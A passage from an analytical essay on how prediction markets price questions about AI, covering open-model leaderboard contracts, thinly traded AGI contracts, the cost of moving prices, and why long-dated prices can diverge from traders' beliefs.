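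Kimi K3.1 Pro very probably qualifies on these terms. It scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, and Astra is ten months newer than Opus 4.5. But the market could resolve Yes with open models as much as 13 months behind, so the 86 per cent is almost no guide to whether they will overtake closed ones.

In another question in the list on Manifold, connected with Astral Codex Ten, traders give a 72 per cent chance that open-source AI will remain "at least one year behind proprietary AI". That price is hard to reconcile with the 86 per cent, or with FutureSearch's estimate that open models had trailed by about four months since January 2026. The two markets may cover different periods, and an open model could win one benchmark category while lagging by a year on everything else. Still, the two prices can't both be good guides to the size of the gap.

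Resolution rules are much harder to write when the target moves. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked Metaculus forecasters *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* for several successive years, starting with 2024. The question opened four days before LeCun's post and attracted 126 forecasters. The answer was No for 2024 and Yes for 2025. Metaculus then annulled the question for 2026, so it counts as neither.

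Metaculus' reason for the annulment is unknown. It can't have been a failure to agree on the models of 1 January 2026, the date the 2026 question was about, because the series shows a resolution date of 21 October 2025, more than two months earlier. More likely, the criteria had stopped working by then, perhaps because their benchmarks or models were out of date. The series was due to stay open until the end of 2027, which makes a problem with the criteria more plausible than a problem with one year's evidence.

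Annulment at least keeps a false result out of the record. But it wastes the work of people who made forecasts for 2026 and removes what would have been the most informative year, coming after R1 and the Chinese releases that followed it.

The Yes for January 2025 and the No on LeCun's claim a year later don't conflict, because a model can be at the frontier without being the best. In the settled questions, open models matched GPT-4 with time to spare and reached the frontier at least once, but they did not pass the best closed models. Forecasters seem to have had the direction right. However, none of the settled questions helped predict the next change, when open models took most of the tokens on two public gateways without leading in quality.

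### A place on a leaderboard

Polymarket's contract had the clearest rule of the settled questions. It would pay Yes holders if any open-source model had one of the three highest scores on Chatbot Arena (now Arena) "at any point" by 31 December 2025, with ties counting. Yes sold for 99.9 cents in the last trades Struct shows, so the contract almost certainly paid them. Accrue's *Will an open-source AI model become Top 3 this year?* (2025) lists the contract's trading volume as $35,000, while Struct lists $48,000. The two sites may count volume differently or may have recorded it at different times.

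R1 is the likely cause. A trader on the LeCun market noted that R1 ranked sixth on Arena, and another replied that three of the models above it had appeared in the previous month, so it would have ranked about third before that. The contract depended on open models' best day of the year, so a few days in third place in February were enough for Yes, even if no open model was near the top in December. Testing whether open models were catching up for good would have required a rule based on a fixed date or an average.

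Part of the $48,000 had little to do with forecasting either. At least $7,100 of it traded at 98 cents or more. One trader spent about $1,330 at 99.9 cents to earn $1.33, a small return on a result that everyone already knew.

Manifold's *EOY 2025* (2024), a tiny market, resolves Yes if the best closed model leads the best open one by less than 50 Arena points on coding at the end of 2025. The gap was 58 points in July 2024. Under the formula behind such ratings, a 58-point lead means winning 58.3 per cent of head-to-head votes, and a 50-point lead means winning 57.1 per cent. A shift of about one vote in 80 could therefore move the gap across the cut-off and change the outcome.

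One of the market's eight traders expected Arena to saturate, meaning that users would no longer be able to tell good answers apart and the gap would shrink even if the models did not converge. The market's creator offered to switch to any newer version of the coding ranking, which is a sensible way to keep the market usable but leaves traders unsure what they are betting on. If the ranking disappeared altogether, the market would settle at 50 per cent. This rule pulls the price towards 50 in proportion to the chance that the ranking closes. It is not known how the market settled.

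FutureSearch's automated forecast uses a much stricter test than Polymarket's contract did. An open model has to be the single top-ranked model on a major overall leaderboard for at least 91 days in 2027, a quarter of the year, with a tied day counting as half.

FutureSearch reaches its 13 per cent estimate in two steps. It first gives a 35 to 45 per cent chance that an open model takes first place at all in 2027. It says this has never happened on a broad index. The 13 per cent implies that, if an open model does take first place, it or several open models in turn would hold the lead long enough about one time in three. The main evidence for this second step is that a leading model is typically replaced after only about seven weeks. An open model would need almost two typical spells in first place while competing with several closed developers that have more computing power.

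The calculation is sensible, but it dates from when the best open model was 9 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index. After K3.1 Pro the gap was about 3 points, so the chance of an open model briefly taking first place has probably gone up, though the chance of it staying there may not have changed much. Whoever settles such a forecast would also have to decide whether to count the time before the weights are released. Moonshot's delay was twelve days, which is 13 per cent of the time required.

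### Real money on use

No live real-money contract appears to pay out if open models overtake closed ones in usage. The closest existing contracts compare developers. Exchanges constantly list new contracts, so one on open-model usage may be added later.

Polymarket has run weekly contracts on which model family earns the most from use. Struct lists one from April 2026 on Z.ai, a developer of open models. The contract settles on estimates from the firm Anera Intelligence, with ties broken alphabetically, so Anthropic would beat OpenAI. If the data are late, Polymarket uses what is available by 7 pm Eastern Time on the second day after the week ends.

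That rule is admirably specific, but a win for Z.ai would not mean that open models had overtaken closed ones, and a loss would not mean the opposite. Suppose the week's revenue divides like this:

| Developer | Type | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | 30% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 15% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 20% |
| Z.ai | Open | 20% |
| Moonshot | Open | 15% |

The contract on Anthropic would pay out even if open models together had 55 per cent of spending, as long as Anthropic had the largest share of any single model family. Adding up the prices for the open families gives the chance that one of them comes first, but no combination of these contracts gives the chance that open models together have more than half. The contracts are also based on spending, and open models have a smaller share of spending than of tokens.

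Kalshi's weekly contract on OpenAI's market share comes closer to measuring use. We have not found its data source, and the measured share depends heavily on which source it uses. Most of OpenAI's customers probably go to it directly, so a share measured on OpenRouter would be far below one based on all traffic. Even with good data, a fall in OpenAI's share could just as easily come from a gain for Anthropic's closed models as from one for DeepSeek's open models.

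The same price can also appear on more than one platform. In December 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced prediction markets based on Kalshi's (Fortune, *Coinbase announces stock trading and new Kalshi-based prediction markets*, 2025). DeFi Rate's *Coinbase Prediction Markets* lists Kalshi as the non-exclusive source of Coinbase's contracts. A Kalshi price repeated on Coinbase therefore counts as a single forecast.

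A contract on use that settles cleanly would not be hard to write. It could pay if models from a fixed list of open developers handle more than half of the tokens in OpenRouter's public data in a given week, with a date after which revisions no longer count. But open models had already passed that mark by the middle of 2026, while their share of all use remained unknown. A price near 100 cents would therefore be correct without showing whether open models had overtaken closed ones in total use. A contract on total use would address that question directly, but somebody would have to choose a number at the deadline, as Manifold's moderators did.

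## How little money sets these prices

By 11 June 2026, people had traded $78,000 on Polymarket's contract that pays if OpenAI announces AGI before 2027. Struct counts 504 traders and 3,371 trades, or about $23 a trade. On 18 May, with the price at 14 cents, only $10 changed hands in 24 hours, according to Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. The displayed probability still rose by half a percentage point that day.

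In April 2026, Kalshi's contract on an AGI announcement before 2031 also had little money in it. Its open interest was $1,725, the total that everyone who turned out to be right would have shared. The contract for 2029 had a spread of 9 cents between the best offers to buy and sell. If the midpoint is 60 cents, a trader who puts the probability anywhere between about 56 and 64 per cent has no reason to accept either offer, so the price cannot distinguish between those views.

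Trading may have picked up in September, after Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", but no later count for these contracts has been found.

### Where a price of 12 per cent came from

Struct's list of recent trades in the OpenAI contract covers the six days to 11 June. Its 25 entries make up 11 deals for about 330 contracts, and one of the same two accounts was on one side of every deal. One account was selling Yes at 13 cents. The other was selling No at 88 cents, which has the same effect on the order book as offering to buy Yes at 12 cents. Both were selling contracts they already held, and their offers set the odds that Polymarket showed that week.

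Most Polymarket contracts have more participants. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) examined 600 of the site's markets in early 2026 and found that the supply of standing offers in the median market was as concentrated as if 32 equally active accounts had provided them all. Only a small group of niche markets depended on one to three accounts. The AGI contract is probably among the more thinly supplied markets, although six quiet days in June are not a fair comparison with Dubach's four weeks of trade data.

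### AI contracts that do trade

The other AI contracts in the table, all from Polymarket, drew between 3 and 370 times as much. The June figures come from Struct, the January figure from Accrue's *which company has the best ai model end of january*, and the November figure from Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* For scale, the table also includes a contract on Elon Musk's tweets, which Astral Codex Ten cites as an example of pure gambling, and the 2024 election contract on Donald Trump. The figure for the Trump contract comes from *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026).

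| Polymarket question | Volume | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI announce AGI before 2027? | $78,000 | 11 June 2026 |
| Will OpenAI release GPT-5.6 by 15 June? | $225,000 | 11 June 2026 |
| What will Anthropic be worth when it lists? (8 outcomes) | $319,000 | 4 November 2026 |
| How often will Musk tweet this week? | $686,000 | January 2026 |
| Will Anthropic have the best model at the end of June? | $1.82 million | 11 June 2026 |
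| Who will have the best model at the end of January? (25 outcomes) | $29.0 million | After settlement |
| Will Trump win the 2024 election? | $818 million | After settlement |

Bets on a single week of Musk's tweets drew almost nine times as much money as the contract on OpenAI and AGI had in its whole life. Kalshi's market on the World Cup winner had drawn $1.2 billion by mid-July, about 15,000 times as much as the AGI contract.

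Thin trading is normal for the questions that forecasters care about, which makes the AGI contract look less unusual. Asterisk sorted through about 194,000 Kalshi and Polymarket markets and kept 6,797 that somebody might find useful. The median market on a risk such as war or a bank failure had $82,000 of volume, and the median for all useful markets was recently about $42,000. The heavily traded contracts that the exchanges advertise are exceptions, and a few enormous markets raised the average to about $1 million.

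High volume doesn't always mean traders know much, either. Of the $29.0 million traded on January's best model, $7.5 million was on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company with practically no chance. Accrue's *which company has best ai model end of november* shows the same pattern for 2025, when Mistral drew $2.7 million of the $7.5 million total and also settled at zero. Some of these traders were presumably buying No at 99.9 cents to earn a tenth of a cent with almost no risk. Others may have been trading with themselves to inflate the volume. Dubach found signs of this in about 1 per cent of trades in the median market and 22 per cent in the worst, and the method catches only the most obvious cases.

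The January total also exceeds the $25 million in volume that Asterisk counted, over more than two years, for contracts on which laboratory leads. The two sources must have counted different contracts or measured volume differently, so neither figure is a reliable measure of the AI market's size.

The Anthropic contract's prices were imprecise, even though its question was well defined and its volume was four times the AGI contract's. On 4 November, Yes on the leading range, $1.50–1.75 trillion, cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3, a spread of 5.6 cents. Polymarket's page gave three probabilities for that range: 65.5 per cent at the top, 68 in its list of common questions and 62.8 in a commentary. Exactly one of the eight outcomes would pay $1, but buying Yes on all eight cost $1.14 and selling Yes on all eight would have brought in 88 cents.

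### What it costs to move a price

In July 2026, these were the cheapest offers of Yes on Kalshi's contract on OpenAI having the top model:

| Price of Yes | Contracts on offer | Cost of buying them all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | 270 | $10.80 |
| 5 cents | 650 | $32.50 |
| 7 cents | 167 | $11.69 |
| 8 cents | 518 | $41.44 |
| Total | 1,605 | $96.43 |

For about $96, one buyer could take every offer below 9 cents, which would more than double the asking price. She would own 1,605 contracts in return. If a fair price was 4 cents, they would be worth about $64, so distorting the price would have cost her about $32.

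The AGI contract on Polymarket had $9,139 of standing offers to buy and sell in June, by Struct's count, so someone who took every offer of Yes would have spent less than that. Dubach found that the best buying and selling prices typically account for only about 14 per cent of the contracts in the first ten price levels. If the AGI contract was typical, a purchase of several hundred dollars would have begun to push up its price.

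Low-priced contracts are also expensive to trade relative to their price. In Dubach's sample, the median spread was 13 per cent of the price for contracts at 10–20 cents, compared with 4 per cent for those near 50 cents. A trader who bought at 14 cents and sold a minute later could expect to lose almost 2 cents. Baird-Remba (2026) reports in *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* that patchy trading led to outsized price moves even in financial contracts, whose subjects professionals know well.

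On Manifold, the cost of moving a price follows from the market maker's formula. In the simplest version, a pool of *y* Yes and *n* No contracts gives a price of *p* = *n* / (*y* + *n*), and *k* = *y* × *n* stays fixed. At price *p*, the number of No contracts in the pool is therefore

*n* = √*k* × √(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Each unit of play money that someone spends on Yes adds one No contract to the pool, and the buyer takes out only Yes contracts. The cost of moving the price from *p* to *q* is therefore the increase in *n*:

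√*k* × [√(*q* / (1 − *q*)) − √(*p* / (1 − *p*))].

Going from 15 to 30 per cent costs √*k* × (0.655 − 0.420), or about 0.235 × √*k*.

| Pool at 15 per cent | √*k* | Play money needed to reach 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 238 Yes, 42 No | 100 | 23 |
| 2,380 Yes, 420 No | 1,000 | 235 |
| 23,805 Yes, 4,201 No | 10,000 | 2,346 |

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) gives an exchange rate of 100 units to the dollar for 2023–24. At that rate, the middle row comes to $2.35. Manifold's actual formula gives the two kinds of contract different weights, but it reduces to this one for any market that opens at 50 per cent. Doubling a price is cheaper than keeping it doubled, because automated traders may soon push it back.

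A sponsor could make the price of an AGI question much harder to move by paying for a bigger pool. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the economist Robin Hanson's version, in which one number, *b*, sets both the liquidity and the sponsor's maximum loss. For a Yes-or-No question that opens at 50 per cent, that maximum is *b* × ln 2, and moving the price from *p* up to *q* costs a trader *b* × ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)). A sponsor prepared to lose $10,000 could set *b* at about 14,400, and moving the price from 15 to 30 per cent would then cost about $2,800.

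Polymarket began with an automated market maker and switched to an order book. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* argues that an automated market maker is worth the subsidy only while traders are scarce. Traders became plentiful in sport and election markets, but the AGI contract, which also trades through an order book, has very few.

### Whether a pushed price comes back

Older research mostly suggested that other traders quickly undo attempts to manipulate a price. In a racetrack experiment published in 1998, the effect of random bets on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. But bettors see similar races every day and broadly agree on what a horse's odds should be.

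Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one they bought Yes until the price had risen 5 percentage points, in another they bought No until it had fallen by 5, and they left the third alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

Prices recovered fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that. Even after 60 days, they were still higher in the Yes group and lower in the No group than they would otherwise have been. Prices were harder to shift in markets with more traders, more activity or a matching question on Metaculus. A follow-up using a currency that users could exchange one for one with dollars gave broadly similar results, so play money doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

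Rasooly and Rozzi left out of their experiment any market that would have cost more than 200 units, or $2, to move by 5 points. They bet on two thirds of the rest, so their bets cannot have cost much more than $1,100 in total.

In their model, some traders treat the price as evidence and move their own estimates towards it, which may explain why the effect lasts. If they trust it completely, the price doesn't recover at all. In a simulation with 11 traders who ignored the price but disagreed widely about the event, the price recovered by only about 40 per cent, because the few traders who thought it wrong had too little money to push it all the way back. Both conditions seem likely in markets on AGI, where opinions differ enormously and few people are confident in their own.

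The results don't transfer directly to AGI markets. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded questions that would settle after 2025, because such questions are less typical of other platforms. They accept that very long-running markets may be relatively easy to manipulate, in which case the experiment understates how easy AGI markets are to manipulate. But the average market in the sample had 27 traders and the largest had 300, while Manifold's question on AGI before 2027 had 309 in May 2026, so that question is probably fairly hard to manipulate. The copy of Metaculus's general AI question, with 23 traders, is the sort of market they found easy to shift, though the matching forecast on Metaculus should make it harder to shift.

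Traders also correct honest mistakes. Polymarket's OpenAI contract reportedly doubled to 30 per cent after Jensen Huang's remark in late March, but it was back at 14 per cent by 18 May. The correction took at most eight weeks, but for part of that time anyone quoting the price would have overstated the odds.

Nobody has shown that anyone manipulated an AGI contract. But a company about to list its shares might like headlines about rising odds, and $100 is very little for it to spend on them.

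### Why money stays away

An expert who sees a wrong price has little to gain from correcting it. Suppose she knew that OpenAI's true chance in Kalshi's July contract was 20 per cent. She could buy all 1,605 contracts offered below 9 cents and expect $321 back, a profit of about $225 before fees. She might make a little more on the more expensive offers. On an AGI contract, she might also have to wait until 2031 to be paid, and could then lose a dispute over what counts as an announcement.

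Most large financial markets also have customers who trade to protect themselves. An airline that buys oil futures doesn't mind paying slightly too much, and the overpayment rewards the traders who study oil. Asterisk names energy traders and shipping companies as natural users of contracts on the 2026 war in Iran. AGI contracts have no obvious users of this kind. A translator who fears for her job might want a $50,000 payout if AGI arrives. The 50,000 contracts she needs would cost $6,500 at 13 cents each, but Polymarket's June order book could hardly have supplied that many near that price. The contracts would also pay out based on a statement by OpenAI, which might come years before or after she lost her work.

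Without people like her, every dollar one trader wins comes from another who thought he was the better forecaster. Only people who believe they are unusually well informed, or who enjoy gambling, have a reason to trade.

The platforms have little reason to fix this. According to Struct, Polymarket's AGI contract had produced $71 in fees by June. Mancino and colleagues found that sport, politics and cryptocurrency made up 92 per cent of the site's trading volume from January 2024 to March 2026.

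Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked in January 2026 why billions of dollars in trading had not changed society as he once predicted. One possible answer he gives is that Kalshi and Polymarket lack the questions that important disagreements depend on, such as whether scaling will lead to AGI and whether AI will be misaligned. Such questions take years to settle, depend on other events or have no clear test. He sees little reason for a platform to tackle these problems while sport is so lucrative.

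Asterisk reports that monthly volume in useful markets peaked at $534 million around the 2024 election and was about $466 million in early 2026, even though the exchanges grew enormously in that time. Most of that trading was on questions that settle within 90 days. Asterisk also argues that a story must already be quite big to attract enough traders for a useful price. That is a problem for AGI forecasts, which would be most valuable before everybody was talking about AGI.

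### Whether a thin market is a wrong one

A thin market can still be accurate. If it costs only $96 to make a price wrong, it also costs little to correct it, and one informed trader may be enough. AI contracts do attract such traders. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes a handful of accounts that bet OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. Asterisk notes that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets. Insider trading is unfair to other traders, but Alexander points out that it should make prices more accurate.

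However, this correction works only if the error is large enough to be worth somebody's time. Suppose that *N* contracts are on offer at an average price of *c*, and that a trader values the work of reading the rules and forming a view at *E* dollars. If she puts the probability at *p*, she will trade only if *N* × (*p* − *c*) is greater than *E*, or

*p* > *c* + *E* / *N*.

Kalshi's July order book had 1,605 contracts on offer at an average price of 6 cents. A trader who wanted an expected profit of at least $100 would buy them only if she thought the probability was above about 12 per cent. An asking price of 4 cents could therefore remain even if every well-informed person thought the probability was 10 or 11 per cent. If 100,000 contracts were on offer at the same average price, she would buy if she thought the probability was above 6.1 per cent.

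It is also hard to say who the informed trader on AGI would be. An OpenAI employee can know that a model is coming out on Thursday, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about what a company will announce in 2029. A contract on such an announcement might become very accurate in its last few days, when insiders know the plan, but be of little use in the years before.

Mancino and colleagues tested whether money on Polymarket goes to accurate markets or just to popular ones. They took the 1,000 markets with the highest volume between January 2024 and March 2026 and kept the 679 that had settled Yes or No and had a usable price a week before settlement. They gave each market an attention score based on its volume, number of trades and number of traders. Its information score was 1 minus the gap between the price a week before settlement and the outcome, so a price of 90 cents on an event that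 happened scores 0.9. They counted an information score of at least 0.75 as high, and the top quarter of the 1,000 markets by attention score as high-attention.

| Attention | Information | Markets | Share of volume | Average error a week before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 152 | 41.2% | 2.6 points |
| High | Low | 19 | 22.1% | 54.8 points |
| Low | High | 363 | 27.0% | 3.3 points |
| Low | Low | 145 | 9.8% | 54.5 points |

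About 68 per cent of the money was in markets with high information scores, and Mancino and colleagues conclude that Polymarket is mainly an information market. Of the money in popular markets that scored poorly, 79 per cent was in four contracts on the 2024 presidential election, which was hard to predict. The other 15 contracts covered subjects such as the Champions League, Iran and a possible TikTok ban. Among the less popular markets, 71 per cent scored high, compared with 89 per cent of the popular ones.

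The score partly measures how easy a question is. A market priced at 50 per cent will be off by 50 points whatever happens, so it counts as low-information even if 50 per cent was exactly right. A price of 20 per cent counts as high-information if the event doesn't happen, even if the true chance was 2 per cent. Polymarket's AGI contract would score high if OpenAI made no announcement in 2026 and the price a week before the deadline was 25 cents or less. That score would be little evidence that 12 per cent had been a good forecast in June.

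The sample also includes only heavily traded markets. The 679 markets averaged about $12 million in volume, roughly 150 times that of the AGI contract, and Mancino and colleagues warn that their result describes deep markets, not the whole platform. Even the "low attention" group traded heavily compared with AGI markets.

Deep markets can also be badly wrong. In January 2026, Alexander thought several thousand traders with $6 million at stake had probably found the best available odds that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power that month. A later contract, with a deadline of 28 February, was priced at 1.9 cents one week before it settled Yes.

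Asterisk's comparison is closer to the AGI case because it includes smaller markets and groups markets by how long they lasted. Higher volume was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. There are exceptions, such as the research cited in *Price as Focal Point* (2026), in which the small exchange PredictIt was more accurate than Kalshi and Polymarket on the 2024 elections. But AGI contracts run for many months or years, so low volume is a warning sign for them.

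## Why the price of a distant event can differ from its probability

More money in the market would make AGI prices harder to manipulate, but even a heavily traded price can differ from what traders believe. The price is not always the average of their beliefs. A long contract also ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere, and a dollar may be worth more or less to its owner once AGI exists. These last two effects matter much more for AGI contracts than for a bet on Saturday's football match, where they are negligible.

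### Whose belief the price reflects

On 18 May 2026, Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 stood at 14 cents. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) showed that such a price need not equal the traders' average estimate of the probability.

In his model, traders care only about expected profit, and each has a fixed budget that is unrelated to her beliefs. She puts all of it on Yes if she thinks the probability is above the price, and all of it on No if she thinks it is below. Take 100 traders with $100 each and a price of 14 cents:

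- 14 traders put the probability above 14 per cent. They spend $1,400 and get 10,000 Yes contracts.
- 86 traders put it below 14 per cent. They spend $8,600 on No at 86 cents and also get 10,000 contracts.

Every Yes contract must be matched with a No, so this market balances. The price equals the share of traders whose estimate is above it, but it doesn't show how far the estimates are from the price. The 14 traders above it might think the probability is 15 per cent or 100 per cent, and the 86 below it might think 13 per cent or zero. At a price of *p*, the average estimate can be anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², which is 2 to 26 per cent here. Kalshi's price in April for an OpenAI announcement before 2030 was 44 cents, which gives a range of 19 to 69 per cent.

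Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that people rarely stake everything they have. They started with traders for whom each doubling of wealth is worth as much as the last. Such a trader, with wealth *y* and belief *q*, buys

*y* × (*q* − *p*) / (*p* × (1 − *p*))

contracts, where a negative number means buying No. With $100 and a belief of 20 per cent, she buys about 50 Yes contracts at 14 cents and spends $7. In Manski's model she would spend the whole $100 and get 714.

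Each trader's purchases are proportional to her wealth, *y*, and to the gap between her belief, *q*, and the price, *p*. Purchases of Yes and No therefore balance when the sum of *y* × (*q* − *p*) over all traders is zero, which happens when *p* is the average belief, weighted by wealth. A trader with $10,000 counts as much as 100 traders with $100 each. Wolfers and Zitzewitz think this weighting could improve the forecast if accurate traders become richer over time. That is less reassuring for AGI, because so few AGI contracts have settled that the wealthiest traders presumably made their money on something else.

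When traders' beliefs are similar, other attitudes to risk move the price only slightly away from the average belief. With beliefs spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was typically within about one point of the average. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also found that market prices were close to, though somewhat more extreme than, the average estimate in an American football contest with a mean of 1,320 participants per game. Gjerstad (2005), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, likewise argues that the gap Manski found depends heavily on traders' attitudes to risk and the spread of their beliefs.

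So for football, Manski's problem is mostly theoretical. But Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices may be less useful near 0 or 1 dollar, when beliefs are very widely spread, or when something limits trading. AGI contracts often meet more than one of these conditions. Suppose 80 of 100 equally rich traders put the probability at 2 per cent and the other 20 put it at 60 per cent. Their average is 13.6 per cent, but the price depends on how they treat risk:

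| Traders' attitude to risk | Price |
|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk, so they stake everything | 20 cents |
| Each doubling of wealth is worth the same | 13.6 cents |
| Much more cautious (a relative risk aversion of 5) | 6 cents |

The bottom row uses the level of caution that best fit the football data. Someone who puts $20 into an AGI market for fun and doesn't mind losing it may behave more like the traders in the top row.

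Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) calls Manski's paper something of a red herring, because supporters of markets claim only that a price predicts well, and Manski did not show that another way of combining beliefs predicts better. This is a good reply for elections, where people can check many old prices against results. AGI markets offer almost no results to check, so what the price measures matters more.

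### What waiting costs

Both sides of a contract pay in full at the start and may wait years for the result. Suppose a contract settles in four years, the true probability is 5 per cent, and a safe deposit pays 4 per cent a year. A dollar in the deposit grows to 1.04⁴, or about $1.17. A trader who knows the true probability compares both sides of the contract with that:

- Yes costs *c* and pays 5 cents on average. It beats the deposit only if 0.05 / *c* is more than 1.17, so *c* has to be below 4.3 cents.
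- No costs 1 − *c* and pays 95 cents on average. It beats the deposit only if 0.95 / (1 − *c*) is more than 1.17, so *c* has to be above 18.8 cents.

A trader who knows the true probability is 5 per cent does better by leaving her money in the bank at any price between about 4 and 19 cents. If enthusiasts push the price to 15 cents, buying No for 85 cents earns her only 2.8 per cent a year on average, and she could lose her stake. The price can therefore stay wrong even if many well-funded traders know it is.

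The range gets wider as the wait gets longer:

| Years to settlement | Prices at which neither side beats the deposit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 to 8.7 cents |
| 2 | 4.6 to 12.2 cents |
| 4 | 4.3 to 18.8 cents |
| 8 | 3.7 to 30.6 cents |

For a given wait, the range has the same width whatever the true probability, about 14.5 cents for four years. At a true probability of 5 per cent, nearly all of the range lies above 5 cents, while at 50 per cent it is centred on 50 cents, running from 43 to 57. A long wait therefore mostly lets prices stay too high on unlikely events and too low on likely ones.

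Forgone interest also discourages people from trading at all. A buyer of Yes and a buyer of No together put up $1 and get $1 back four years later, when a deposit would have given them $1.17. Both can expect to beat the deposit only if their probability estimates differ by at least 17 percentage points.

A trader doesn't have to wait for settlement, though. If she bought No for 85 cents and the price of Yes fell from 15 to 8 cents within a year, she could sell at 92 cents for a gain of about 8 per cent. This limits the argument, but her profit depends on other traders changing their minds, and they have the same reasons to stay away.

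A platform could fix the problem by paying interest on money in open positions. Kalshi and Polymarket have both done this for some positions, but it is unclear what terms currently apply to their AGI contracts. The effect depends on the difference between what the platform pays and what the trader could earn elsewhere. If the deposit pays 4 per cent, the four-year range shrinks to between 4.6 and 12.1 cents when the platform pays 2 per cent, and to between 4.8 and 8.6 cents when it pays 3 per cent. The range disappears when the platform also pays 4 per cent.

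The difference between price and probability disappears only for people who would otherwise keep their money in a deposit. Someone who expects to earn 8 per cent a year from shares would still not want to buy either side of the contract at prices between about 4 and 18 cents, even with 4 per cent interest on the contract. People who expect AGI soon may well think they can earn more than 8 per cent by owning AI companies.

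Past trading fits the prediction that distant long shots are overpriced. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to compare prices with how often the events happened. Le fitted the equation

ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the price and *f* the frequency of the event. If *a* is zero and *b* is 1, prices match frequencies. If *b* is larger, long shots happen less often than their prices imply. On Kalshi, the average *b* rose from 0.99 in the last hour before settlement to 1.32 more than a month before it. With *a* at zero, a *b* of 1.32 turns 14 cents into about 8 per cent. For political contracts *b* was 1.73 at that distance, which gives about 4 per cent, while for entertainment it was 0.96, so 14 cents needed almost no correction.

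Le's study has no AI category and groups together everything more than a month away, so none of these corrections is reliable for AGI. Interest can't be the whole explanation, because a dollar earns only about a third of a cent in a month.

### What a dollar is worth after AGI

A trader may also care about when she gets paid. If AGI makes her rich, another dollar will matter less to her than it does now. Let a dollar be worth *v* times as much to her if the contract pays as it is if the contract doesn't. She puts the probability at *q* and buys Yes at *c*. She gains 1 − *c* dollars with probability *q*, each worth *v*, and loses *c* dollars with probability 1 − *q*. She breaks even when

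*q* × *v* × (1 − *c*) = (1 − *q*) × *c*,

so the most she will pay is

*c* = *qv* / (*qv* + 1 − *q*).

If she thinks AGI has a 40 per cent chance and expects a dollar to be worth a quarter as much to her afterwards, that is 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14 cents. A quarter is a plausible value. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to her, *v* is a quarter when AGI makes her four times as rich.

In a market where everybody thinks as she does, a price of 14 cents could therefore reflect very different beliefs:

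| Value of a dollar if the contract pays (*v*) | Belief behind a price of 14 cents |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% |
| 0.25 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 8% |

The last row describes people who think AGI would hurt them. A translator who fears for her job would value a dollar more if she lost her income, so she might pay 14 cents for a contract that she thinks has only an 8 per cent chance of paying out. Chen (2026) similarly argues that technology shares are a partial hedge, because they would probably rise if AI disrupted the economy enough to reduce people's earnings.

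Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody collects and *v* is zero. If the trader assigns probability *d* to AGI killing everyone before the contract pays, she multiplies *v* by 1 − *d*. If *q* is 40 per cent, *v* is a quarter and *d* is 30 per cent, the most she will pay falls from 14 to 10 cents.

How much this matters depends on what triggers the contract's payout. Most real-money contracts pay out on a company's announcement, which by itself barely changes what a dollar can buy. If great wealth or disaster would come only years later, the winner has time to spend the money, so *v* should be fairly close to 1. It would be much lower for a contract that paid only once AI had transformed the economy.

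It also seems unlikely that many people trading $23 at a time adjust for how wealthy they would be after AGI. If enough traders ignore this, their purchases will push the price towards their beliefs. But large traders may make the adjustment, and it moves the price in the opposite direction from the wait for payment, so the two effects could cancel only by chance. A price of 14 cents could be too high for an event with a 5 per cent chance because traders don't want to tie up money in No, or too low for one with a 40 per cent chance because the people who expect it don't value the payout.

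### From contracts to interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in a 2023 essay that if people expect money to be worth less after AGI, they should also change how much they save, which would affect interest rates. Bonds trade in a huge market and don't depend on a definition of AGI, so using interest rates to infer expectations about AGI would avoid both thin trading and awkward wording.

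The argument concerns real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save now, and some will want to borrow against their future income. If they expect AI to kill them, they also have less reason to save. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to attract lenders. Leaving uncertainty aside, the standard model gives roughly

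*r* = *i* + *k* × *g* + *x*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *i* is people's impatience, *g* is expected growth in consumption, *x* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *k* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Suppose *i* is zero and *k* is 1. Growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 2 per cent. Raising growth to 10 per cent gives a rate of 10 per cent, and so does leaving growth at 2 per cent and adding an 8 per cent yearly chance of extinction.

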